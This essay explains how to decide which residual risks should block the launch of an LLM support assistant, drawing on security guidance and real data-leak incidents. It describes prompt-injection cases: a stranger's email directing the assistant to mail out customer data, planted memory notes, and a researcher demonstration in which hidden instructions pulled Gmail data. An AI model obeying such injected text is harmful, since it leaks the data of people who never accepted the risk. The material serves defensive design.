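# Residual risks that should block the launch of an LLM feature

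## What is a residual risk, and when does it block a launch?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Companies build LLMs into products such as chatbots, search tools, and assistants that read and answer email. Before releasing one of these features, a company adds safeguards and then must decide whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is small enough to launch. It needs a rule that blocks the launch when that risk is too large.

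Five terms recur in these decisions, and they also apply to a firm that wants to give its sales staff laptops full of customer files. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguard, such as someone leaving a laptop on a train and the finder reading every file. To reduce that risk, the firm encrypts the disks. Residual risk is what remains once the planned safeguards are in place, such as a thief snatching a laptop while it is open and unlocked. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is prepared to bear for a given aim. This firm will accept losing a laptop or two a year for the sake of its sales visits, but not strangers having time to read through its customer list. Risk acceptance is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to proceed despite a particular residual risk. For example, the sales director signs a note saying that the visits are worth the chance of a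 snatched laptop. A launch blocker is a stated condition that stops a release for as long as it holds, such as any of the laptops having an unencrypted disk.

*Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, so it is a matter of degree and usually involves guesswork. A blocker, such as an unencrypted disk, is a fact that a technician can check.

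### The parts of an LLM feature

Suppose a company sells helpdesk software to several hundred businesses, among them a bicycle shop and a dental practice. Its newest feature is a support assistant that reads email from a business's customers, searches their records, can send email, and keeps notes between sessions. The records of all the businesses are stored on shared infrastructure.

The model is the component that produces text, and the helpdesk company rents it from an AI laboratory. The prompt is everything the model receives at once: the company's standing instructions, the incoming email, and whatever else the software adds. Retrieval finds relevant records and pastes them into the prompt. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to them, in this case a record search and a way to send mail. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out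 actions through tools. Memory is the notes that the software saves in one session and feeds to the model in later ones. Tenants are customer organisations that share the service, in this case the bicycle shop and the dental practice.

A cyclist writes to the shop about a late refund. The software puts the company's instructions, the cyclist's message and any old notes into a prompt. The model outputs a request to search for the order, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt. The model then drafts a reply, outputs a request to send it, and writes a note that this customer prefers email to the telephone. The model never accesses the database or the mail server directly. It only produces text, which ordinary code may or may not act on. A deterministic control is a safeguard built into that code, so its result does not depend on the model's judgement.

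The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, an open guide from a long-running software security community, warns that security reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component. In its breakdown of responsibilities for a rented model, the supplier runs the model and its servers, but the customer must still secure the application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. The helpdesk company therefore has to prevent almost everything that could go wrong with the support assistant. The guide also includes "unacceptable outcomes" in what a team writes down when it first frames the task, before it has chosen a model.

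### Prompt injection, and why it may never go away

Anyone can email a bicycle shop, so its incoming email is untrusted content, meaning text that someone outside the user's and the developer's control could have written. That email goes into the same prompt as the company's own instructions. Prompt injection happens when untrusted content contains instructions and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, without logging in to anything, a stranger might send the shop an apparent complaint that tells the assistant to look up other customers' addresses and send them to him.

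In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that this weakness may be permanent. He disputes the comparison with SQL injection that comes naturally to people from web security. Programs use SQL to query databases. A careless web page inserts a visitor's input directly into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL where the page expected a name can get the database to run it. This problem has been known for nearly thirty years and has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with a marked gap and supplies the visitor's input separately as the value for that gap, so the database never treats the input as part of the command.

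An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the instructions, the email and the retrieved records as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Developers can train a model to give more weight to their own instructions, mark outside text as such, or run a detector over incoming messages. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have it. They make attacks less likely to succeed, by amounts that testers can measure, but they do not remove the vulnerability. Blocking known phrases is the least effective measure, because an attacker can always reword the request.

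The blog post proposes a different model of the problem, the "confused deputy", an old term for a high-privilege program that a low-privilege user tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. On this view, however, an LLM is "inherently confusable", and a designer should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. Similarly, a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such precautions, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs."

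Current models do take in instructions and data as one stream, but the conclusion "never" is less certain because it rests on their design rather than on measurement. A model might learn the distinction so well that attacks almost always fail, or some later kind of model might have it built in. The post's wording is suitably cautious, with phrases like "very possible" and "a good chance". For a launch decision, it is enough that no equivalent of the parameterised query exists on the day of release, and there does not seem to be one yet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote in May, still describes input controls as only partly mitigating the common risks.

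In one respect, prompt injection looks worse than SQL injection did, because makers of LLM features have no complete fix for it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few had applied the complete fix that was available. It took about a decade of breaches before better defaults spread.

A blocker therefore has to name a specific outcome. "Prompt injection is possible" doesn't work because it is true of every LLM feature that reads untrusted text, so a company that adopted it as a blocker would never launch any of them. A usable blocker is "text in an incoming email can make the assistant send a customer's record to an outside address without a person approving it", which is either true or false of a given build. The company can make it false with a deterministic control, such as having the mail tool hold every message until a member of staff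 releases it, even if the model is still just as easy to confuse.

But controls of this sort make the feature less useful. Under the Willison and Bista rule, an assistant that is reading a stranger's email should not be able to search the bicycle shop's records or send mail in its name, because the stranger has no right to do either. Applied strictly, the rule leaves a feature that can do little more than sort email. How much of the product to restore depends on how much risk is tolerable.

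### What the NIST framework settles

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide published in January 2023, gives no figure or general standard for when a residual risk should block a launch. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Tolerance depends on the use, on law and industry norms, and on the organisation's priorities and resources, and it will probably change over time. Where no established guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", and they can use the framework to manage risk only after doing so. NIST concedes that a framework of this kind may not be readily applicable where nobody can yet say what level of risk is tolerable.

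The NIST framework is firmer about when to stop. If an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Like a launch blocker, this stop ends once its condition no longer holds. NIST's examples of unacceptable risk are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is actually occurring, and catastrophic risk. These fit the support assistant badly, because no customer has been harmed before launch and a leaked refund history is not a catastrophe. Only the example of imminent, significant harm could apply, and the framework leaves the company to decide whether one dental patient's record in a stranger's inbox is "significant". The framework therefore supports the principle that some residual risks should stop a release, but gives little help in identifying them.

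Trying to eliminate risk altogether can be counterproductive, according to NIST, because it spreads scarce effort over things that matter little. A list of forty launch blockers would have that effect. NIST also points out that failing to measure a risk properly doesn't show that it is either high or low, so a team that has never tested its assistant against hostile email has no grounds for recording that risk as small. Residual risk, NIST notes, falls directly on end users and other affected people. At the helpdesk company, the people who would accept the risk are not the dental patients who would bear it, which is a reason to write down what the company has accepted and why.

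NIST is revising its *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). According to the notice that now precedes the framework, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. None of these changes affects the framework's guidance on risk tolerance or on when to stop.

Security agencies have come closer to naming an acceptable level of risk. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners says that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A company that took this literally would drop the support assistant, or at least keep it away from the dental practice. But the same document recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which suggests that it expects agents to be involved in some of them. The restriction therefore reads better as a starting position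 that a company needs good reasons to leave. The NCSC's guidance is slightly softer, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It says that benefits are likely "particularly where tasks are repetitive, well-understood and low risk", and that organisations should start small.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that by August 2026 the NCSC was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for autonomous agents. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the interim advice starts from how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk the organisation will accept. If the consequences of a failure would exceed that tolerance, the organisation should add safeguards beyond those in the model. Combined with the NIST passage and the December argument, this advice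 gives a workable order. The company first adds safeguards, then holds the release for as long as a named outcome exceeds its tolerance. If no safeguard could bring that outcome within tolerance, the company builds the feature without an LLM or doesn't build it.

### Launch blockers and capability thresholds

Laboratories that train the most powerful models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add stronger safeguards or hold a model back. A threshold might concern, for example, a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These thresholds cover what a model could do in any use, while a feature's launch blocker covers only what one product can do with the data and tools it has.

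The risk of a model and the risk of a feature built on it can easily differ. A model far below every threshold will still put a dental patient's record into an email to a cyclist if the search tool returns records from the wrong tenant and nothing downstream catches the error. The OWASP AI Exchange states that "the model is not the system", so conclusions about a model's security do not automatically carry over to the application, the retrieval layer or the tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the support assistant, in which an agent sorts support tickets and fetches account information. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and because the agent still relies on permission decisions it stored at start-up, the attacker gains access to billing and refunds. No test of the model's abilities would have found that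 fault. Conversely, a laboratory may hold back a model because of its hacking skill, although a feature that used it only to summarise a shop's public help pages would have next to nothing to leak.

Official practices for powerful agents now use some of the same terms. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of what they call super intelligence agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should start or resume such work only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk, and after an incident they should document the residual risk they have accepted. A product team could adopt both practices unchanged.

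The agencies' central definition is less useful for deciding whether to block a launch. They use "control incident" for an incident involving significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an action that results from prompt injection as instructed. The definition therefore excludes a case where the support assistant mails out the bicycle shop's customer list because a stranger's message directed it to, but may well include one where the assistant does the same thing unprompted during another task. This distinction helps someone investigating why an agent misbehaved, but the decision to block a launch shouldn't depend on it, because the shop's customers lose the same data in both cases.

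## Which residual risks should block a launch?

The support assistant can go wrong in dozens of ways, from misspelling a cyclist's name to sending a dental patient's records to a stranger. Most of these risks belong on a list that someone monitors after release. Six properties help the company identify the few that should block the launch.

A risk is worse if an outsider can set it off. The bicycle shop can discipline an employee who misuses the assistant, but anyone in the world can email the shop under an invented name. Software security teams have long graded flaws this way. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative scale for grading flaws during software development, rates a flaw that lets an anonymous stranger run code on a server as Critical, the top grade. If the attacker has to log in first, the flaw is Important, one grade lower. Microsoft notes that a login makes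 it possible to identify the attacker afterwards. An outsider can also set off a risk without meaning any harm. For example, a cyclist might ask an ordinary question and get a dental record back.

It also matters who gets hurt. If a stranger gets the assistant to write him a rude limerick, only he sees it. Microsoft's 2023 post introducing its severity grades for AI, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, puts a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker sees it. The grade rises if other users see the response or if it feeds into decisions that affect them. A dental patient has probably never heard of the assistant and certainly never agreed to its risks.

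Some harm is permanent. The shop can correct a mistaken refund by the end of the week, but if it reveals an address to a stranger, it can't make him forget it or delete his saved copy.

A risk is easier to accept if an independent check is required before the model's mistake can cause harm. The check could be done by a person, or by ordinary code that the incoming email can't influence. A second LLM that checks the same email isn't independent, because the email could confuse it too.

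Harm that is hard to detect lasts longer. A reply with the wrong customer's details looks like every other reply in the outbox. The shop may find out only if the patient learns of the leak and complains, so the company can't count on noticing the first leak and switching the feature off.

Finally, some failures persist or spread. A false note that the assistant saves goes back into its prompts every day afterwards. An email would spread like a computer worm if it made the assistant forward it to other shops that use the same assistant. Microsoft rates network worms Critical in the server part of its sample scale. It rates lasting changes to data in a common setup Important and temporary ones Moderate.

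No single property is enough to block a launch. For example, any stranger can provoke a clumsy reply that nobody can unsend, but that doesn't justify blocking the feature. A workable rule is to block the launch if the harm would fall on people who never accepted the risk, could happen before any independent decision, and could not be repaired because it would be permanent or continue unnoticed. The case for blocking is stronger if outsiders have access, because more people might try to cause the harm. This rule is a judgement, and a company with a different risk tolerance could weigh the properties differently.

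### How Microsoft grades similar failures

In its published severity table for AI systems, Microsoft grades prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The grade drops to Important if the user has to click on something first. For example, the injection is Critical if a stranger's email makes the assistant send him the shop's customer list as soon as the email arrives. It is Important if the email makes the assistant put a link into a draft, and the list leaks only when a shop employee clicks on it.

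Requiring a click makes the attack slower and less certain, but the click isn't an approval, because an employee who clicks on "track this order" doesn't know that the link's web address contains the customer list. Microsoft acknowledges a similar limitation in its sample scale, where a warning on a user's own computer can lower the grade regardless of how good the warning is or how likely people are to click through it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. When deciding whether to launch, a team should count a click as an independent decision only if the person saw all three first.

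Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model) as a vulnerability, though it listed it as one in 2023. It gives no reason for the change, but the new position makes sense for the support assistant. No customer loses anything if a stranger learns that the assistant must be polite and sign off with the shop's name. A company that had put a database password in those instructions would have a real problem, but the mistake would be putting the password there.

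Microsoft rates the exposure of one customer's data to another by how the data gets out. Its table for online services rates missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data as Critical. This grade applies if the software hands over the data directly, for example because the record search fails to check which business is asking and returns a dental record to the bicycle shop. The AI table rates getting the model to reveal another user's confidential input as only Important. This grade applies if an attacker works the data out by questioning the model, and then only if he can be confident enough that the result is right. Microsoft doesn't explain why this is less severe, but a likely reason is that text obtained from a model this way may be incomplete or made up.

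The lower grade, Important, therefore covers fewer cases than it appears to, and a team that gave it to every chatbot leak would underrate most of them. A rented model does not normally retain what one business typed when it answers another. If the dental practice's text turns up in the bicycle shop's session, the surrounding software most likely put it there, through a shared cache or a badly filtered search, and the online services grade of Critical applies. If a stranger uses prompt injection to take the text without anyone clicking, the leak is also Critical under the AI table.

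The AI table also has no row for notes that an assistant saves between sessions, so a company has to grade a planted note by what the note later causes. Microsoft says the list may not cover every type of vulnerability.

### From bug reports to a launch rule

Microsoft's security response staff use both tables to rank reported bugs by severity. The tables don't determine whether a new product may ship.

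Microsoft uses a "bug bar", a minimum standard that sets out which security flaws a product must not have at release. According to Microsoft's *Phase 1*, a 2012 guide to starting a software project, the project team negotiates the bar at the outset and a security adviser approves it. The team must never relax it afterwards, even as the release date approaches. The team records a grade for every security bug, and a Final Security Review examines those that remain unfixed. If part of the product needs outside attack testing, the team must resolve the testers' findings before that part can ship. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* adds that a team from outside the development group must carry out the final review.

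Setting the bar at the start of a project works because nobody yet knows which bugs will fail it or how long they will delay the launch, so nobody has much reason to argue for a lower one. A company can still revise its standards between projects, as Microsoft did with system prompts.

Microsoft wrote those rules when its products came out every year or two. Some of its services now change several times a day, and Microsoft (2024) describes moving to measure security throughout development, with automated tools where possible. New features and material changes still get a final security and privacy review before release, according to Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview*. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the bug bar for AI features. The supplement now refers readers to the AI severity table.

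Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* still bans relaxing the bar, though it allows time-limited exceptions with management approval. But its example of a bar requires teams to fix known Critical and Important flaws within a specified time, which could run past the launch date. A company that wants these flaws to block a launch has to require the fixes before launch.

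### What the assistant can finish on its own

A bug bar grades flaws that someone has already found. A team can use three concepts from the OpenAI guide to find the worst outcomes a new agent could cause.

An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. For the support assistant, this includes every record its search can return, its saved notes and every email address in the world. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. If the search code returns only the bicycle shop's records during that shop's sessions, the dental patients are outside the blast radius, whatever mistakes the model makes. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision.

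OpenAI illustrates these concepts with an agent similar to the support assistant, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one on its own. But it has still read the sensitive records, and their contents might get out by another permitted route. The company therefore has to limit both what the agent reads and what it can send.

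Suppose the helpdesk company makes staff approve every outgoing email. The assistant can no longer mail out the customer list on its own, but it can still save notes without approval. The worst effect it can complete on its own is now a false note that influences replies for months, so the company has to look at the memory next.

A team can also use these concepts to ignore failures that don't matter. OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads a file with instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may try to do both, but rules in the code repository block the changes. The agent wastes some time, but the finished software is unaffected. Similarly, if the support assistant addresses a message to a stranger and the mail tool refuses to send it, the attempt is worth recording but shouldn't block a launch.

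OpenAI also advises testing tools in combination. A record search is fairly harmless in an agent that can't send anything, and so is a mail tool in an agent that can't read anything private, but an agent with both could send private data out. A team that approved each tool separately could miss its most important launch blocker.

OpenAI offers no unit for measuring blast radius, so two engineers could disagree about how large one is. The concepts help a team find the worst outcome, but its company still has to decide whether it can tolerate that outcome.

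### Can a score decide?

OWASP, the security community behind the AI Exchange, has tried to put a number on such risks. Version 0.8 of its scoring system for agents, AIVSS, starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. OWASP then raises the score according to what the agent can do:

score = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory across sessions, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if the flaw is under active attack, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

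In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false information in a database that a public relations agent relies on. The CVSS score is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5, and T is 0.97. The agent's abilities add about 3.1 points, raising the score to 8.9 (High). This score assumes weak or no safeguards. Partial safeguards would lower it to 7.4 (still High), and strong ones to 5.9 (Medium).

These scores would make a poor launch rule. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score High or Critical, so the scores do little to separate blockers from lesser risks. Strong safeguards cap the score at 6.7, or Medium, so a rule against High scores would let through any flaw once they were in place. A rule against Medium scores would be too strict, because even with strong safeguards the public relations agent would pass only if all ten factors dropped to zero, which would remove most of what makes it an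 agent.

OWASP doesn't propose either rule. It recommends that a committee combine the scores with its own judgement to class systems as high, moderate or low risk, with closer review for the riskier ones. It also describes the 0.67 floor as provisional until there is data from real deployments.

Parts of the method are still useful. Safeguards count as strong only if they are effective, validated and consistently enforceable, which a launch team can check without calculating anything. The scales for autonomy, opacity and memory also help with three of the six properties. An agent scores 0 for memory if it keeps nothing, 0.5 if it remembers only within a session, and 1 if it remembers across sessions, as the support assistant does. But none of the ten factors covers whether the harm is reversible or whether the victim accepted the risk. When most of a score comes from the agent's abilities,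 OWASP advises limiting those abilities rather than relying on a patch for the underlying flaw, and this advice suits the support assistant well.

OWASP is also working on decision trees, which lead to an action instead of a number. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the original outcomes as Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle and Immediate. These concern how soon to deal with a flaw, so a launch team would need to add an outcome for not releasing.

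### Sorting eight risks

The table below is an unofficial illustration that applies the rule to eight risks of the support assistant. "Restrict" means launching with fewer functions or users so that the remaining harm stays within the company's tolerance. "Accept" means launching and monitoring the risk.

| Risk | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to a cyclist contains a dental patient's record | Block | The patient never accepted the risk, and nobody can recall the email |
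| A stranger's email makes the assistant send him other customers' addresses | Block | The data leaves before anyone at the shop sees the message |
| A stranger's email plants a note that steers later replies | Block | The note could affect other customers for months without anyone noticing |
| The assistant promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe | Restrict | The shop can absorb small mistakes, so staff approve only promises above £50 |
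| A junior employee uses the assistant to read notes meant for the manager | Restrict | Only managers get the search function until it follows staff permissions |
| Someone sends thousands of emails to slow the assistant down | Restrict | The trouble ends when the emails stop, and a limit per sender and overall keeps it small |
| Someone gets the assistant to reveal its standing instructions | Accept | Nobody else loses anything, provided the instructions contain no secrets |
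| The assistant gives the wrong opening hours | Accept | A cyclist wastes a trip, complains, and the shop corrects the information |

Some of these decisions would change with the customer. At the dental practice, the notes meant for the manager might be a colleague's treatment records, and a wrong answer might concern painkillers instead of opening hours. The company could reasonably block the launch there over either risk, or launch for the bicycle shop first.

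The wording of each blocker should name who starts the failure, how, what happens, and which check is missing:

1. A customer of one business emails that business and receives any part of another business's records, and no code outside the model has checked which business the records belong to.
2. A stranger sends an email whose text makes the assistant send a customer's data to any address other than the one on that customer's file, and no member of staff has approved the message.
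3. A stranger sends an email whose text makes the assistant save a note that the model receives in a later session, and neither a member of staff nor a fixed list of permitted entries has limited what the note can contain.

The missing check matters because failed test attacks alone are weak evidence that the feature is safe. A tester might try fifty emails without extracting a record, but a real attacker can keep trying. An engineer can look for the check in the code and then test whether the assistant can get around it.

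The wording also allows ordinary work. Under the second statement, the assistant can answer a cyclist's question about her own order without approval, as long as the mail tool sends the reply to the address on file. If someone pretends to be her, the reply still goes to her. Under the third, the assistant can record that she prefers email to the telephone by choosing from a short list of preferences.

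### Would these rules block every useful agent?

A critic might say that these blockers rule out any agent worth buying. The support assistant is useful because it reads strangers' email, looks things up and replies, and the second blocker applies to that combination.

The objection fails for most of the assistant's work, because routine replies to the address on file need no approval and staff review only the unusual ones. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for an agent that pays invoices. The agent can pay routine invoices, but a person has to approve the renewal of a software subscription that is about to lapse. Even if the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, signing a new contract was never part of its task.

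OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. A receptionist who finds the assistant useless might paste a patient's file into a free chatbot instead. A blocker that is too broad can increase the risk it was meant to prevent. OpenAI suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and considering wider powers once there is evidence that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in presenting controls and usefulness as compatible, and it gives no figures for how much useful work is still possible under these limits.

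The objection holds when the blocker forbids the product's main selling point. Suppose the helpdesk company wants an agent that negotiates with bicycle suppliers while the shop's staff are asleep, writing to new addresses and quoting customers' orders. Requiring approval would remove the reason for buying it. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline on which abilities an agent may combine without supervision, would also count against the agent. The company could limit it to known suppliers and leave customers' details out of its messages. If those limits made the agent worthless, the blockers would have stopped a useful product, and the company would have to decide whether it could tolerate the risk.

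### Should expected loss decide?

Another critic might prefer that the company multiply the probability of each harm by its cost, add up the results, and launch if the feature is worth more than the total.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 emails a day for each of 300 businesses, and one reply in a million contains another business's record. It would send nearly 11 million replies a year and leak about 11 records. At £2,000 a leak, the expected loss would be about £22,000 a year. By this calculation, a feature that earned £1 million would be worth launching.

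These numbers are invented, and the company would struggle to find real ones. Confirming a leak rate of one in a million would take several million test replies, and a rate for accidental leaks wouldn't apply to a stranger who searches for wording that causes a leak and then reuses it. The £2,000 probably covers the company's legal fees and lost business, but not the harm to the patient. A single faulty filter could also expose every business's records at once.

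Severity scores can't supply the missing information. OWASP warns that equal differences between its scores don't represent equal differences in harm or financial loss, so nobody should average them. Multiplying them by a probability wouldn't make sense either.

Expected loss is a better guide when the harm is common, limited and easy to compensate. If the assistant wrongly promises a refund in one reply out of 500, at an average cost of £30, the shop can work out the total cost of these mistakes and compare it with the cost of staff time. It can then use that comparison to set the approval limit, for example at £50. These mistakes put no stranger's private data at risk, and the shop itself pays for them.

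The objection also has some force when people already do the job badly. Suppose receptionists at the dental practice send one letter in a thousand to the wrong patient, while the assistant would do so once in a hundred thousand. Holding back the assistant because the mail tool doesn't yet check addresses would leave patients worse off. That is a good argument for launching, as long as the company has measured both rates and a stranger can't raise the assistant's rate by sending it a malicious email.

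## Why does another customer's data in a reply block a launch?

If a cyclist asks a support assistant about a refund and receives part of someone else's dental record, ordinary software has usually put that record in the prompt, though occasionally someone has trained the model on it. The helpdesk company controls both the prompt and the training data, so it can require a design in which the record never reaches the model, rather than accept a low rate of leaks.

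### Six routes from one business to another

Retrieval often relies on an index that stores each record as a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search can find records on similar subjects even if the words differ. Suppose the helpdesk company keeps every business's records in one index and searches all of it. A cyclist asks about "my appointment on Tuesday", meaning a brake repair, and the closest match is another business's record of a dental appointment. The software pastes that record into the prompt and the model answers from it, so the data leaks without an attacker. To prevent this, the search code must restrict every query to one business's records, or the company must give each business its own index.

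A cache saves results so that the software doesn't have to produce them twice. If it files each answer under the text of the question alone, and a patient asks the dental practice "When is my next appointment?", a cyclist who later sends the same words to the shop will get the patient's answer. Again, this can happen without an attack. The label on each saved answer, called its key, must include the business and, for personal answers, the individual customer.

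Sessions can get mixed up when a server handles many conversations at once. For example, if two emails arrive in the same second, a programming error could store both in the same place and send each sender the other's answer. Busy traffic is enough to trigger the error. The software should attach the business's identity to each request, compare it with the identity on any data that comes back, and discard whatever doesn't match.

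The fourth route is a tool with too much access. The record search might log in to the database under a single account that can read everything, so the only limit on a search is what the model writes in its request, such as "business: bicycle shop". The model could name the wrong business by mistake, but a stranger could make this leak much more likely by using prompt injection to make it name the dental practice. The code should ignore the model's choice of business, identify the business from the mailbox that received the email, and log in with credentials that open only that business's records.

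Saved notes also contain customer data. If the software files them under a customer's name, a note about John Smith the dental patient will turn up when John Smith the cyclist writes to the shop. *V4. Model Memory and Storage*, part of a list of security requirements for LLM features, requires long-term storage to prevent users from retrieving each other's data or inserting false records for each other. Retrieval can happen by accident, but false records are more likely to come from an attacker. Separate storage for each business prevents both if the code enforces the separation when saving and reading notes.

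Finally, the data may be inside the model. The helpdesk company might fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on old emails from all its businesses to teach it a friendly tone. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so this one might repeat a patient's email to anyone. An innocent question could trigger this, though someone who knows how the email begins is more likely to get the rest. Filters on the search don't help, because the text is now in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The company has to prevent this leak before training, by leaving private data out or by training a separate version for each business.

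### Why the company can demand a guarantee

For every route except fine-tuning, the control works before the model receives any text. An email arrives at the bicycle shop's address, and the mail software labels the session with the shop's identity. When the model requests a record, the search code, not the model, adds that label to the query. The database returns only the shop's records, and the code checks their labels again before pasting them into the prompt. However often the model mistakenly requests the dental practice's records, it gets an empty result.

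Telling the model never to mention other businesses' customers would only make a leak less likely, because prompt injection has no complete fix. But the company can keep the dental record out of the shop's prompts without solving prompt injection, because the leak comes from a defect that an engineer can find and repair.

Ordinary code has bugs too, so the "guarantee" only covers the design, and the incidents below are all failures of ordinary software. But once a faulty filter is repaired, it works for every email, however the sender words it. The helpdesk company's older, non-AI search screen already has to keep the businesses apart, so the standard isn't unusually harsh. The assistant adds an index, a cache and a set of notes that the old checks may not cover.

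The guarantee also doesn't stop a stranger from using the assistant to get a customer's address out of the shop's own records, which the assistant is allowed to read. Separate indexes take more work to run, and the company can't train one model on everybody's email.

### What went wrong at OpenAI and Asana

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains a 2023 leak in which the model played no part. OpenAI kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reused a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection returned answers in the order it received requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the expected type, the server accepted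 it and showed one user's details to another.

On 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, a bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards. Some users could also see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, patched the bug, and contacted the affected subscribers. It believed that extremely few subscribers' data had actually reached someone else.

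OpenAI also added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The helpdesk company's blocker requires code outside the model to check which business a record belongs to, and it should specify that this check is done on the record that comes back. OpenAI's server had requested the right user's data but received another user's, so a check on the outgoing query would have missed the error.

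Asana, which makes project management software, had a similar failure in a feature much closer to the support assistant. On 1 May 2025 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside data and tools, so that customers could ask a chatbot about their projects. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, a bug could have exposed one organisation's information to MCP users in others. The bug appears to have been there from the start, and Asana found it on 4 June, nearly five weeks after the release.

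Asana shut the server down and fixed the code. In the status entries copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the shutdown as maintenance on 5 June and didn't mention a bug until 16 June, the day it notified customers. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset all the connections, according to a statement quoted in SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), so customers had to reconnect by hand.

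Asana notified every customer whose staff had used the server but said little else about the bug, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana still asked customers to check what they had accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so it relied on the recipients to remove the leaked data.

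The notice gave the cause as a bug in Asana's code but didn't describe it. Lee Neely, an editor at SANS, attributed the problem to incomplete enforcement of access controls. He said users could see only the types of data they were allowed to see, but could see them in other customers' accounts. A tester who checked only whether junior staff could see managers' projects could have approved the feature.

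A case from September 2026 did need an attacker. ChatGPT runs each account's code in a container, an environment meant to be sealed off from other accounts' containers. But the containers all fetched software packages from one internal service, which let them attach text to a package. Check Point Research, a security group, found that one account's container could read text that another's had attached, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. In the group's demonstration, the victim's session read hidden instructions from the service, fetched data from the victim's Gmail account, and passed it to the attacker's session. The victim first had to use a prompt or shared conversation that the attacker had supplied.

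Check Point says that OpenAI has closed this path. The evidence is the researchers' own demonstration, which shows that the theft was possible but not how many victims there were, if any. A team that reviewed only the places meant to hold customer data would probably have skipped a service that delivers software packages.

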